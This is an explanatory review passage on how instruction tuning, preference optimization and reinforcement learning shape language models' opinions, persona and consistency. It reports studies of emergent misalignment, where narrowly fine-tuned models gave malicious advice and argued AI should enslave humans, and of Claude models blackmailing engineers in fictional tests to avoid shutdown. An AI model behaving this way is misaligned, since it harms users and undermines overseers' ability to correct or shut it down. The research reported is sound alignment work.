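- *Drift time* is the share of the stage's training steps that the model needs to come close to its highest or lowest probability for that stance (within the 95% confidence interval).

When Llama 3 3B was trained on WildChat, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09, or 9% of the way through training. The change may have come sooner, since the researchers saved a checkpoint only every 500 steps in a run of about 6,000, and 9% is roughly the earliest point at which they could have detected it.

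Training the same base model on Alpaca had a different effect, raising neutral answers on immigration by only 0.01 and supportive ones by 0.15. Both results match the training data, where 72.3% of the WildChat examples most similar to the test questions were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

For example, when asked whether abortion should be completely legal and free, the base model favored it for the first three months and opposed it after that. The WildChat version replied that, as an AI language model, it had no personal opinions, and then listed arguments on both sides. The Alpaca version said yes. Much of the neutrality learned from WildChat may therefore be a stock disclaimer. A model that always gives this disclaimer is very consistent, but its answers reveal no preferences whose coherence could be judged.

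### When preference optimization changes a stance

Bhatia and colleagues next applied three preference optimization methods to the instruction-tuned models: proximal policy optimization (PPO), DPO and SimPO. PPO trains against a reward model and penalizes the network for moving far from its starting point. SimPO is similar to DPO but does not compare the network with its starting point. With two popular datasets of ranked answers, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, the models' stances hardly changed. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers took nearly the same stance and differed mainly in length, tone or style, so the data contained little information about values.

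To test that explanation, the researchers had another model answer 9,453 prompts twice, once in support of a value and once against it, so that they could reward either side. The results below are for immigration, and training started from the Llama 3 3B model that had already trained on WildChat.

- DPO raised support by 0.53 when the supportive answers were the preferred ones. When the opposing answers were preferred, opposition rose by 0.46 but did not become the dominant stance.
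- SimPO raised support by 0.15 when supportive answers were preferred.
- PPO changed support by 0.00 in one direction and −0.02 in the other.

Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to its penalty, and weakening the penalty did allow larger changes. But PPO was not always stable. After instruction tuning on Alpaca, PPO training toward answers that opposed immigration raised the model's opposition by 0.37, compared with 0.26 for DPO. The paper reports the same amounts of drift for Llama 3 3B and Qwen3 4B in this condition, so at least one set is probably a copying error, but both show PPO changing the stance.

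There is similar evidence from much larger models. For *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied only instruction tuning to the base models of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models behaved much like the released ones on alignment dilemmas, refusals, a coding task that invites cheating, and 50,000 real user prompts. The team warns that the result may not hold for other model families or future Geminis. It also published no scores for the untuned models, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of pretraining from that of instruction tuning.

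Changing the instruction data is also not a reliable way to remove a trait. Google DeepMind's follow-up post, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, reports that filtering out examples with an unwanted property often works surprisingly poorly.

### Eleven mixtures of opinion

Bhatia and colleagues used instruction datasets without controlling which opinions they contained. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) chose the mix of opinions themselves. They started with multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys and compared three pairs of groups: Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with no more than a high school education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. They kept only the questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale.

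The researchers used half of the questions for training, each in 25 reworded versions. For each pair of groups, they built eleven training sets, in which the share of examples giving the first group's answer ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. Each set on political party had 2,500 examples.

They trained three base models of similar size: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Every training path began with instruction tuning, and some continued with DPO, with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), or with both in either order. GRPO is an algorithm for outcome-based reinforcement learning, and the rewarded outcome here was an opinion. For each prompt, the program picked one group's answer at random, with probabilities set by the mixture, and rewarded the model for choosing it. The last stage of each path used the chosen mixture, and earlier stages used a balanced one.

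The *agreement score* is the share of the model's answers that match the first group, leaving out answers that match neither group. *Amplification* is how much further the agreement score is from 50% than the training mixture is, on the same side. For example, if 70% of the training examples give the Democratic answer and the trained model's agreement score with Democrats is 85%, amplification is 15 points.

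Llama 3.1 8B agreed with Democrats on 72% of questions after instruction tuning on a 60% Democratic mixture. With DPO as the second stage, it agreed on 75% for the same mixture. After DPO and then GRPO, it agreed on only 74%, even with an 80% Democratic mixture.

The next table averages amplification over the three models, the three pairs of groups and the eight mixtures between 10% and 90%, excluding 50%. "Trained questions" are the original wordings of questions that the models had seen in reworded form.

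| Training path | Trained questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 15.4 | −5.0 |
| Instruction tuning, DPO | 16.5 | −6.6 |
| Instruction tuning, GRPO | 8.9 | −7.7 |
| Instruction tuning, DPO, GRPO | 4.4 | −10.3 |
| Instruction tuning, GRPO, DPO | 12.9 | −8.8 |

A model that always gave the majority opinion in its training set would gain 25 points on average, with 40 points from a 60% mixture, 30 from a 70% mixture, and so on. Instruction tuning followed by DPO produced about two-thirds of that gain. The amplification persisted when the researchers added five general-knowledge examples for every opinion example.

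The models also moved toward the majority on new questions, but by less than expected from the mixture. Pairs of Llama models that leaned in opposite directions were 62.8 points apart on trained questions and 29.2 on new ones, so a little under half of the learned difference carried over.

### Why a majority grows

The training methods have different targets, which explains much of the pattern. For a given question, let p be the share of training examples that give the Democratic answer.

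The instruction-tuning loss is lowest when the model's probability for the Democratic answer equals p, the share of Democratic answers in the training mixture, whatever the starting probability. A 60% mixture should therefore produce a 60% probability. However, the agreement score counts only the model's most probable answer, so a model that learned this mixture perfectly would favor the Democratic answer every time and score 100%. Some of the amplification after instruction tuning therefore comes from the scoring. Near the balanced mixture, the models' confidence was below 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

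Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the full answer probabilities, comparing them with the spread of answers within each group. Amplification shrank on every path, most of all for instruction tuning alone, but it stayed above zero. This second score can also exaggerate amplification. Suppose 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans favor a policy, and a model trained on a 60% mixture favors it with probability 0.60. The model has only reproduced its training data, but its probability is farther from the Republican share than the Democratic share is. If every question were like this, the score would show complete agreement with Democrats. This is a real concern because the two parties gave similar answers to many of the questions. Sampling many answers and counting how many match each group would be a cleaner test.

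DPO can amplify the probabilities themselves. If only the two groups' answers are in play, its loss is lowest when

log-odds after = log-odds before + (1/β) × log(p / (1 − p)),

where β is a setting that was 0.1 in this experiment. With p = 0.6, the odds of the Democratic answer are multiplied by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that began at 50% would end at about 98%. The trained models did not get that far on average, but the formula shows why a modest majority in the data can become a near-certainty in the model.

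GRPO also favors the majority's answer, since that answer earns a reward more often. But GRPO trains a model by comparing eight sampled answers to the same prompt, which works only if the answers differ. If a model already gives one answer with probability 0.95, all eight samples match about two-thirds of the time, and the model learns almost nothing from the comparison. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is why GRPO adds so little after DPO, which leaves models confident even when the mixture is balanced.

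These results show that training on a mixture of opinions can make a model's answers more one-sided without changing the model's size, which is one form of the narrowing that persona concentration predicts. The evidence is strongest for DPO, which made the models both one-sided and confident.

### Reasoning before answering

The researchers also trained versions of the models that reason before choosing an option. For instruction tuning and DPO, GPT-5.4 wrote a short line of reasoning leading to each group's answer. In these versions, amplification mostly disappeared on the trained questions. For example, a 60% Democratic mixture produced a model that agreed with Democrats on roughly 60% of questions.

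The models were also almost certain of each answer by the time they finished reasoning, whatever the mixture. This made them more decisive than models that answered directly, though they were less one-sided across questions. Each model wrote only its most probable line of reasoning for each question, so the experiment does not show whether repeated samples would end on the same side.

### Undoing a preference

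To test whether later training can reverse a political leaning, Liu and colleagues further trained eleven Llama checkpoints, whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%, on every mixture. A second round of instruction tuning erased any starting preference, and a mixture between 40% and 60% brought every checkpoint back to balance. This is expected, because the target of instruction tuning does not depend on where the model started.

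With DPO, a balanced mixture left the checkpoints close to where they began, because log(p / (1 − p)) in the formula above is zero when p is one half. Moving a strongly partisan model back to the middle took a clear majority of examples from the other party.

Combining DPO and GRPO made a preference even harder to remove. After DPO and then GRPO, no mixture restored balance for 4 of the 11 Llama checkpoints, 5 of the Qwen3 checkpoints and 8 of the OLMo 2 checkpoints. In the reverse order, the counts were 3, 7 and 0. DPO followed by GRPO had amplified the training mixture least, but it also preserved old preferences most strongly. Its low amplification therefore seems to reflect resistance to change, in balanced and partisan models alike, more than neutrality.

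### Same answers, different stability

Two models can give the same answers but differ in how easily those answers change. Liu and colleagues tested this by pushing trained models toward the other group's answers in five ways. The *flip rate* is the share of questions on which a model switches from its preferred group's answer to the other group's. The table shows Llama models that all leaned Democratic after two stages of training, grouped by how they leaned after the first.

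| Leaning after first stage | Prompt suggests the Republican answer | Prompt orders the Republican answer | Steering the network's internal activity | Halving the last stage's changes to the network | Fine-tuning on 40 Republican answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 2% | 14% | 8% | 1% | 26% |
| Neutral | 9% | 39% | 30% | 13% | 29% |
| Republican | 1% | 2% | 5% | 59% | 37% |

Models that began neutral were the easiest to move with a prompt. One possible reason, which Liu and colleagues did not test, is that a balanced first stage teaches contradictory answers and leaves thin margins between them. De Marez and colleagues found that thin margins made some models easier to sway. Models that switched from Republican to Democratic resisted prompts but often went back when the researchers undid half of the last stage, which is unsurprising because that stage had made them Democratic.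 This group contains only eight checkpoints. The contrast between neutral and partisan starts held in all three model families for the two kinds of prompt but not for steering.

### Passing a preference to a smaller model

Ajayi and colleagues conjectured that distillation could make a student model's values more coherent. Liu and colleagues tested the narrower idea that a student picks up its teacher's leaning from data that contain no opinions. Teachers with opposite leanings answered 5,000 questions from each of three sets (sentence puzzles, general knowledge and school mathematics), and students with 1 to 3 billion parameters trained on the answers.

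Students of teachers with opposite leanings ended up 1.5 to 5.6 points apart on the trained opinion questions, depending on the student model, while the teachers were 62.8 points apart. Some of a leaning can therefore pass through unrelated tasks, but here it was less than a tenth. The effect could be larger in commercial distillation, which uses far more data, much of it conversational. Either way, the result is another reason to be cautious when comparing models of different sizes within a distilled family.

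### Answer numbers, model sizes and coherence

When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the options, their models' leanings usually reversed too, which casts doubt on how much the models learned about opinions. For example, a model that had learned to answer "1" when option 1 was "very harmful" tended to answer "1" even when option 1 became "very helpful". Mazeika and colleagues pooled both orders to cancel such habits, and doing the same here would probably remove much of the measured preference. Even the carry-over to new questions could come partly from a bias toward high or low numbers. On religion, for example, the evangelical answer had the higher number in 67% of the trained questions.

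Bhatia and colleagues used free-text answers, which avoid this problem, so their finding that instruction data sets a model's stance is better supported. Their base models could also give usable answers. The base models that Liu and colleagues tested picked the first option on at least 94.9% of questions, so the researchers did not try to measure what opinions those models had acquired in pretraining.

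Neither experiment provides much evidence about the effect of size. Bhatia and colleagues report the same general pattern in all four of their models, but the detailed results in the final version of their paper cover only the ones with 3 and 4 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model only to compare two fine-tuning methods, and it also amplified the mixture. On party questions, instruction tuning followed by GRPO gave an amplification of 11.4 points in Llama 3.1 8B, 13.1 in OLMo 2 7B and 1.9 in Qwen3 8B, although these models are nearly the same size. With such large differences between families, a modest effect of size would be hard to detect without comparing several sizes from one family.

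Neither experiment tests coherence directly, since a model with a stable stance can still have circular preferences. An agreement score of 50% could come from settled but mixed views or from arbitrary answers. Bhatia and colleagues' stance probabilities are ambiguous in the same way because they are averaged over questions and samples. To test whether a more one-sided training set also produces more orderly preferences in a model of the same size, one could fit utilities to forced choices from the eleven Llama checkpoints, with the options presented in both orders.

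## The assistant persona as the source of consistency

With a few thousand examples, Liu and colleagues trained the same base model to answer reliably as a Democrat or as a Republican. Such training might teach a model new opinions one at a time, or it might change which character the model writes as, so that many answers change together. In the second case, a post-trained model is consistent because it writes as one character, and its size matters mainly for how well it does so.

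### Many characters, one assistant

The idea is older than its current name. A writer known as janus described language models as simulators of the characters in their training text in the essay *Simulators* (2022). Shanahan and colleagues (2023) argued that role-play is a useful way to understand what the models do. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gave the idea its present form in *The Persona Selection Model*. They claim no originality and credit janus, Shanahan and several others.

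The argument is that a model has to represent the people in a text to predict it well. If a woman in a story asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, the model needs to represent what David knows and wants to continue the story well. The same is true of speeches, interviews and forum threads, so pretraining teaches a model to simulate many people and fictional characters. A developer can already get a crude assistant from a base model by showing it a transcript in which an assistant answers helpfully, because the most likely continuation is another helpful answer. Post-training then turns this assistant into a more definite character.

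The formal statement of *the persona selection model* treats training examples as evidence. Pretraining leaves the model with a distribution over possible assistants, some helpful, some rude and some manipulative. Each training example pairs a request x with a reply y. It raises the weight of the assistants who would have given that reply and lowers the weight of the others. For a persona k,

new weight of k ∝ old weight of k × P(y | x, k).

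Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives a weight of 0.999 to a careful assistant and 0.001 to a malicious one. When asked for ordinary code, the careful assistant leaves in a security flaw 2% of the time and the malicious one 50% of the time. Each flawed example then multiplies the odds of the malicious assistant by 25, so its weight rises to about 0.38 after two examples and 0.94 after three. If the user had asked for flawed code, perhaps to teach a class on security, both assistants would supply it about equally often and the weights would stay about the same.

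Marks and colleagues state that post-training still leaves a distribution over assistants, which the text of each conversation narrows further. Their account therefore does not imply that the assistant is a single coherent persona. For persona concentration to explain coherence, the distribution must be narrow and must stay narrow when the topic, wording and setting change.

Marks and colleagues are also unsure how long the account will hold. Networks that start from random parameters can learn superhuman chess by reinforcement learning alone, with no human characters to draw on, so goal-directed behavior can arise without a persona. They give two reasons to still expect personas in language models. Post-training may mostly draw out abilities already learned in pretraining, and simulating a character is an easy way to fit training data made up almost entirely of dialogues. The evidence they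 cite for the first reason is mixed. In one study, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in pretraining, while in another, small models appeared to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch.

They expect the first reason to weaken as developers scale up post-training, which would leave more room for goals that belong to no persona. They find the effect on the second reason harder to predict. They have the impression that the account did not become a worse guide to how assistants behave when developers scaled up post-training substantially in 2025, but they offer no measurement to support this.

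### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) ran a version of the coding example by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code and argued that AI should enslave humans. The term *emergent misalignment* refers to this spread from a narrow task to general behavior.

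*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes training GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with nothing but flawed code. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks. It also gave harmful answers 20% of the time to a selected set of open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original GPT-4o never did. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training a model to comply with harmful requests. Training on the same flawed code also had no such effect when the user's message asked for it. The calculation above predicts this, because code that the user requested is no evidence of malice.

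These results suggest that answers about code and answers about power share a cause. If the model had a separate habit for each subject, retraining it on code would not have changed its answers about power. However, 80% of the retrained GPT-4o's answers to the selected questions were not misaligned. If fine-tuning updated weights as in the formula, 6,000 flawed examples should have made malice nearly certain. Perhaps the examples also fit a character who is careless only about code, or perhaps the formula only loosely describes fine-tuning. Either way, the training made the model's answers less uniform without changing its size, which in the variance decomposition means more variance between personas.

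Betley and colleagues also ran the experiment on a base model. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and its instruction-tuned version on the same secure and insecure code. The base model then answered every question with code, so they placed each test question inside the code of a small web application. In that format, base models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers at a high rate, and those trained on secure code did not. The rate was higher than in the instruction-tuned version, so the effect does not depend on the model first being trained as an assistant.

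The comparison of rates is less certain because flawed code in a web application can be hard to distinguish from a misaligned answer. For example, a script that displays "join my cult" is both. The researchers applied a much stricter filter for coherent answers and checked by hand that the remaining misaligned ones usually contained more than insecure code. They still advise caution about the absolute numbers.

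The effect also seems to depend on how capable a model is. It was nearly absent in weaker models, appeared in about 20% of answers from GPT-4o and reached about 50% in GPT-4.1. Betley and colleagues cite other work on chat models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, where the rate rose with size in the Qwen and Llama families but not in Gemma. Larger models may tie more of their answers to one character, so that a narrow change spreads further. That would be an interaction between size and post-training. But larger models may also be better at inferring what flawed code implies about its author. Comparing base models of several sizes would show whether the trend exists before post-training.

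### Finding the assistant inside the network

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of language models as long lists of numbers to see where the assistant lies among the other characters a model can play. They studied three post-trained models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 roles, including an editor, a jester and a ghost, and answered 240 questions under each of five prompts, giving 1,200 answers per role. The researchers then averaged the activity over the answers that stayed in role, which gave each role a position in a space with many dimensions.

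The roles differed most along one direction, which was much the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters lay at one end, and reviewers, consultants and analysts at the other. The models' default assistant lay about 3% of the range from the professional end. On the other main directions, it fell well inside the range. Lu and colleagues define the *assistant axis* as the default assistant's average activity minus the average activity of the roles.

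Base models already contain something like this axis, as the persona account predicts. The researchers extracted the axis from tuned models and added multiples of it to the activations of the corresponding base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, while the models completed openings such as "My job is to". When steered toward the assistant end, the base models more often described supportive jobs such as therapist or consultant, and less often a religious calling.

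Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, tested the related prediction that base models already represent emotions. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity separated emotional scenes from neutral ones perfectly, even though the scenes contained no emotion words. This held in three base models with about 1 to 9 billion parameters and in their tuned versions. Like the assistant axis, this result shows that post-training has existing representations to select from, but it doesn't show that the selected character answers consistently.

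Lu and colleagues also measured how firmly post-training keeps a model near the assistant's usual position. Other language models played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The three models stayed near that position during coding and writing help but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, whichever model played the user. The content of the user's latest message predicted much of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis (R² between 0.53 and 0.77) but little of the change from the previous answer (R² about 0.10). The character a model plays therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just written than on the model's position a turn earlier. They conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant's region.

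In Qwen3, the further an answer drifted from the assistant's position, the more often the model complied with a harmful request on the next turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The type of persona also mattered, since the demon was more often harmful than the angel even though both were about equally far from the assistant.

To limit drift, the researchers devised *activation capping*, which sets a minimum position on the axis. At chosen layers of the network it replaces the activity h with

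h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position along it and τ is the minimum. Suppose v has length 1, the minimum is 5 and the current position is 3. The second term is then −2, and the formula adds 2v, which brings the position up to 5. A position of 8 stays as it is. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, capping cut harmful replies to prompts that impose a harmful persona by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. The researchers picked the settings using the same tests, so the benefit on new ones may be smaller.

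Capping holds a model closer to one character without changing its parameters, so running the forced-choice tests with the cap on and off would show how much of a chat model's coherence depends on staying in character. Lu and colleagues measured harm and ability but not coherence.

### Putting the persona into pretraining

If post-training selects from characters that pretraining supplies, a developer could write a suitable character into the pretraining text. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) did this from the start of pretraining in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They wrote a constitution (a set of values) and had a language model, writing as an assistant with those values, comment on about 10% of the pretraining documents. The comments averaged 53 tokens and added only 0.55% to the training text.

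One model was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, another on the same comments only in the last stage, and a third on none of them. All three then received the same post-training on 300,000 short conversations in which the assistant answers as the same character. Because the models had the same size and post-training, any difference between the finished assistants must come from pretraining or from random variation between runs.

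The models with early comments followed the constitution better and more often made the safe choice in moral dilemmas that the training had not covered. When the researchers inferred priorities from these choices, the models with early comments put truthfulness and justice first, while the others put learning and creativity first. Late comments were enough to make a model resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safety training) but did not change its priorities. The timing of the comments mattered in the comparison at two scales.

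| Advantage of early comments, in percentage points | 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Safe choices in dilemmas, compared with late comments | about 4 | 19 |
| Safe choices in dilemmas, compared with no comments | about 2 | 18 |
| Hard questions about the constitution, compared with late comments | about 7 | 14 |

The growth in the table looks like an interaction between scale and persona. But the larger model had nearly twice as many parameters and was also trained on five times as much text, and two small models are weak evidence about larger ones.

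The assistant did not adopt the pretrained character automatically. When Minder and colleagues replaced the matched conversations with ordinary assistant answers, most of the benefit on dilemmas disappeared. They call the necessary link between the assistant and the pretrained character *persona binding*. They also tested removing every conversation that cited certain articles of the constitution. The model with early comments still cited those articles at 21% of its usual rate, while the model without comments never did, so some knowledge of the constitution had carried over from pretraining.

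Minder and colleagues' evidence does not fully support their conclusion that post-training determines the assistant's persona but cannot install values absent from pretraining. They tried only one kind of post-training, on small models. Bhatia and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both used fine-tuning alone to change the opinions that models expressed, though an opinion on immigration may be shallower than a ranking of values. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that it is untested whether persona binding survives outcome-based reinforcement learning.

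### Traits borrowed from fictional people

The persona account treats training examples as evidence about the assistant, so a story about someone else should have little effect on it. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that such stories can change the assistant anyway. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of them, the helper began to give subtly harmful advice after an insult. The fine-tuned assistant did the same in 16% of ordinary conversations in which the user became rude, and never when the user stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories did so in 0.9% of conversations with a rude user.

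A second experiment tested preferences, which bear more directly on coherence. In the training stories, the helper always gave good advice, and only body language showed whether the helper enjoyed working on spreadsheets or comforting people. After training the model Kimi-K2.6 on these stories, the researchers asked the assistant to choose between tasks, presenting the options in both orders.

| Training stories | Chose spreadsheets over emotional support | Chose logic puzzles over comforting films and books |
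|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| Neutral helper | 43% | 36% |
| Helper likes spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helper dislikes spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

More than half of the shift (29 of 50 points) carried over to logic puzzles, although no story mentioned them. The assistant had acquired something like a general preference for analytical work, so its individual preferences shifted together.

The assistant copied some characters more than others. When helpful and dismissive characters had different quirks, such as changing the subject to bees or to crows, the assistant copied the helpful character's quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive one's in about 10%. System prompts that made the assistant dismissive reversed the preference. The assistant also copied characters with an elite university's name on their mug or sweatshirt more often (49.6%) than otherwise identical characters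 linked to less prestigious universities (21.7%). Post-training seems to have given the assistant a fuller character than its developers specified.

The researchers think their results complicate the persona selection model, since stories about humans provide no direct evidence about the assistant, and no character in pretraining text is likely to talk about bees when told not to do something. They suggest instead that a model extends a learned pattern to any situation it represents in a similar way. On either explanation, giving the assistant a fixed character does not stop other characters in its training data from influencing it. Mixing the stories into text resembling pretraining data may reduce this influence, since doing so made transfer much weaker in a base model.

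### How far does the assistant's character reach?

Outside its usual dialogue format, a post-trained model can still behave like a base model. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 "Please write me a poem about cats" without the markers that set off a user's message, the model continued the text as if it came from a code file. Much of the model's consistency seems to depend on the dialogue format.

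Some of the assistant's preferences do affect text outside its own turns. In another test by Marks and colleagues, a user says that a coin flip will decide which of two requests to make. Heads means a harmless question about dice, and tails means a request for help poisoning a city's water. The text stops just before the result, and the model has to complete the user's sentence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The effect held across 50 variants built from tasks that the model liked or disliked. Its base model usually gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

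Here post-training makes an assistant differ from its base model in one form of consistency. However, the comparison favors the assistant because the researchers chose the tasks from the assistant's list of preferences. The base model may have had other preferences that tasks from this list could not detect.

In Anthropic's work on blackmail, a character that post-training had shaped in conversation did not govern the model's conduct as an agent. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) followed up an earlier finding that models in fictional ethical dilemmas sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The company's summary, *Teaching Claude why*, reports blackmail rates of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4 and no blackmail in any Claude model since Haiku 4.5. *How Anthropic aligns its models*, in the newsletter Data Points, gives the diagnosis that the behavior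 came from the pretrained model and that the standard preference training had used chat data that did not cover work with tools.

The training that fixed the problem also matters for the persona account. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on examples of good conduct lowered one blackmail rate only from 22% to 15%, while the same examples with the ethical reasoning written out lowered it to 3%. The same article reports that 3 million tokens of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas worked as well as 85 million tokens that imitated the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that training directly on cases like the test improved the score on that test but not on separate audits.

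The weights in the formula offer one possible explanation. Refusing to blackmail someone fits a decent character, but it also fits a cautious one who expects to be caught, so the refusal alone changes their relative weights very little. A refusal with its reasons fits the decent character much better. The same logic might explain why the effects of training on flawed code spread widely, since few well-meaning characters would write it unprompted, while those of training on ordinary politeness, which fits most characters, spread narrowly. Nobody has measured these weights, so this is only an interpretation of the results.

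Training that improves a model's results on one test but not on separate audits may make its behavior more consistent only in a narrow range of situations. A coherence score from one kind of question may then not predict the score from another.

The persona account can also explain failures of consistency, which makes it harder to test. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and then reversed itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to combine two conflicting ideas of the assistant, one who says no to simple arithmetic questions and one who knows arithmetic. That may be right, but if a persona can explain both consistent answers and, when the model plays it badly, inconsistent ones, then answers from a finished assistant cannot refute the account.

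### A persona by prompt alone

A stronger test would give a base model a persona without any post-training. If consistency comes from having one character, a prompt that fixes the character should make a base model nearly as coherent as its post-trained sibling. If consistency needs parameters, the prompt should help little and larger base models should do better with or without it. The experiment could run as follows:

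1. Take base models of several sizes with the same pretraining data and no distillation between them.
2. Write a prompt for each of several characters, made of dialogues in which that character answers unrelated questions. Marks and colleagues mention an early example, a prompt with fourteen conversations that developers used to turn a base model into an assistant.
3. Write a control prompt of equal length in which every dialogue has a different speaker.
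4. Put the same forced choices to the model under each prompt, with the options in both orders, and read the probabilities directly.
5. Fit utilities to each character's answers separately, test them on new pairs, and report decisiveness alongside.
6. Repeat the test on the post-trained siblings.

The control prompt is essential because example dialogues also teach a base model to answer in the right format, which could improve its score even without the character. The format and character explanations predict different results, so the control can tell them apart.

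| If coherence comes from | Base model, many speakers in the prompt | Base model, one character in the prompt | Post-trained sibling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Rises with size | Rises with size, hardly higher than with many speakers | About the same as the base model |
| Persona concentration | Low at every size | High at every size | High at every size |
| Size and persona together | Low at every size | Rises with size | Rises with size |
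| Outcome-based reinforcement learning | Low at every size | Low at every size | High if the model had such training |

A rise with size in the third column could still have two causes. Larger models may play a character more consistently, or they may need less of the prompt to infer who the character is. A longer prompt would help separate these. If a small model caught up when given fifty dialogues instead of fourteen, it could play the character consistently but needed more examples to identify it.

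None of the experiments described here runs this test, but several come close. *Story Imprinting* fine-tuned the base model DeepSeek-V3.1 Base on its stories, then used example dialogues to give the model either a helpful or a dismissive character. Each character mostly showed the quirks of similar people in the stories, so a prompt can keep a base model in character well enough to affect its later behavior. But the experiment used only one size of model, and it counted quirks instead of measuring how coherent the model's choices were. Mazeika and colleagues did measure coherence, in politicians simulated by prompting, but their model had already been post-trained.

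Mahbub and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of size, but a tuned model gave the final answers in their study. The study would become a first version of the test if each base model answered the new questions itself, with its own marked claims as the prompt, and the researchers scored its answers for coherence as well as accuracy.

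## Reinforcement learning on outcomes at a fixed size

Post-training might also make a model more consistent without giving it a fixed character, because outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards a correct result whatever voice the model uses. Researchers have studied this mostly in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. They compare a model before and after this training, so the number of parameters stays the same.

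### Sample, check, reward, update

One round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, often 8 or 16, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. A program checks each attempt by comparing its final answer with the known one or by running tests on its code.
3. Each attempt receives a reward r, usually 1 if it passed and 0 if it failed.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make attempts with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable.

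The updated model then writes new attempts, and the cycle repeats. In GRPO, the algorithm Liu and colleagues used to reward opinions, the strength of the adjustment for attempt i depends on its advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ,

where r̄ is the average reward in the group and σ is its standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success then has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure one of −0.58.

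If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every advantage is 0. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the problem then has no effect on the update. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time produces at least one success in 94% of groups of eight attempts, but a model that solves it 1% of the time does so in only 8%. The training therefore mainly affects problems that the model already solves sometimes, and it pushes the success rates on them toward 1. None of the steps adds parameters or specifies a persona.

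### Counting problems solved at least once

A higher success rate could mean that the model has learned to solve new problems or that it solves familiar ones more reliably. Researchers try to separate the two with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. To estimate pass@k, they draw n samples per problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random choice of k samples includes at least one of them:

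pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. They then average the result over all problems.

For example, suppose a base model solves each of ten problems with probability 0.3. After training, it solves seven of them with probability 0.9 and never solves the other three.

| Tries per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
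| 2 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| 16 | 0.997 | 0.70 |

The trained model is more than twice as accurate with one try, but the base model does better with four. The trained model is also more consistent. Two attempts at the same problem are both right or both wrong 87% of the time, compared with 58% for the base model. Oh and colleagues found a similar pattern in the online store, where post-training increased the number of tasks the model always solved and the number it never solved.

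Pass@k can therefore measure consistency. If a model either always solves or always fails any given problem, its pass@k is the same for every k. The more its results vary between tries, the more its pass@k rises with k. A flatter curve after training means steadier results, whether or not the model has lost the ability to solve some problems. However, pass@k does not show whether the model gives the same wrong answer each time it fails a problem.

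### The case that training only sharpens

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured pass@k for models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, before and after outcome-based reinforcement learning. The starting models were mostly base models for mathematics and usually instruction-tuned models for code and problems with images. The trained models did better with few tries, but the starting models passed them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 tries.

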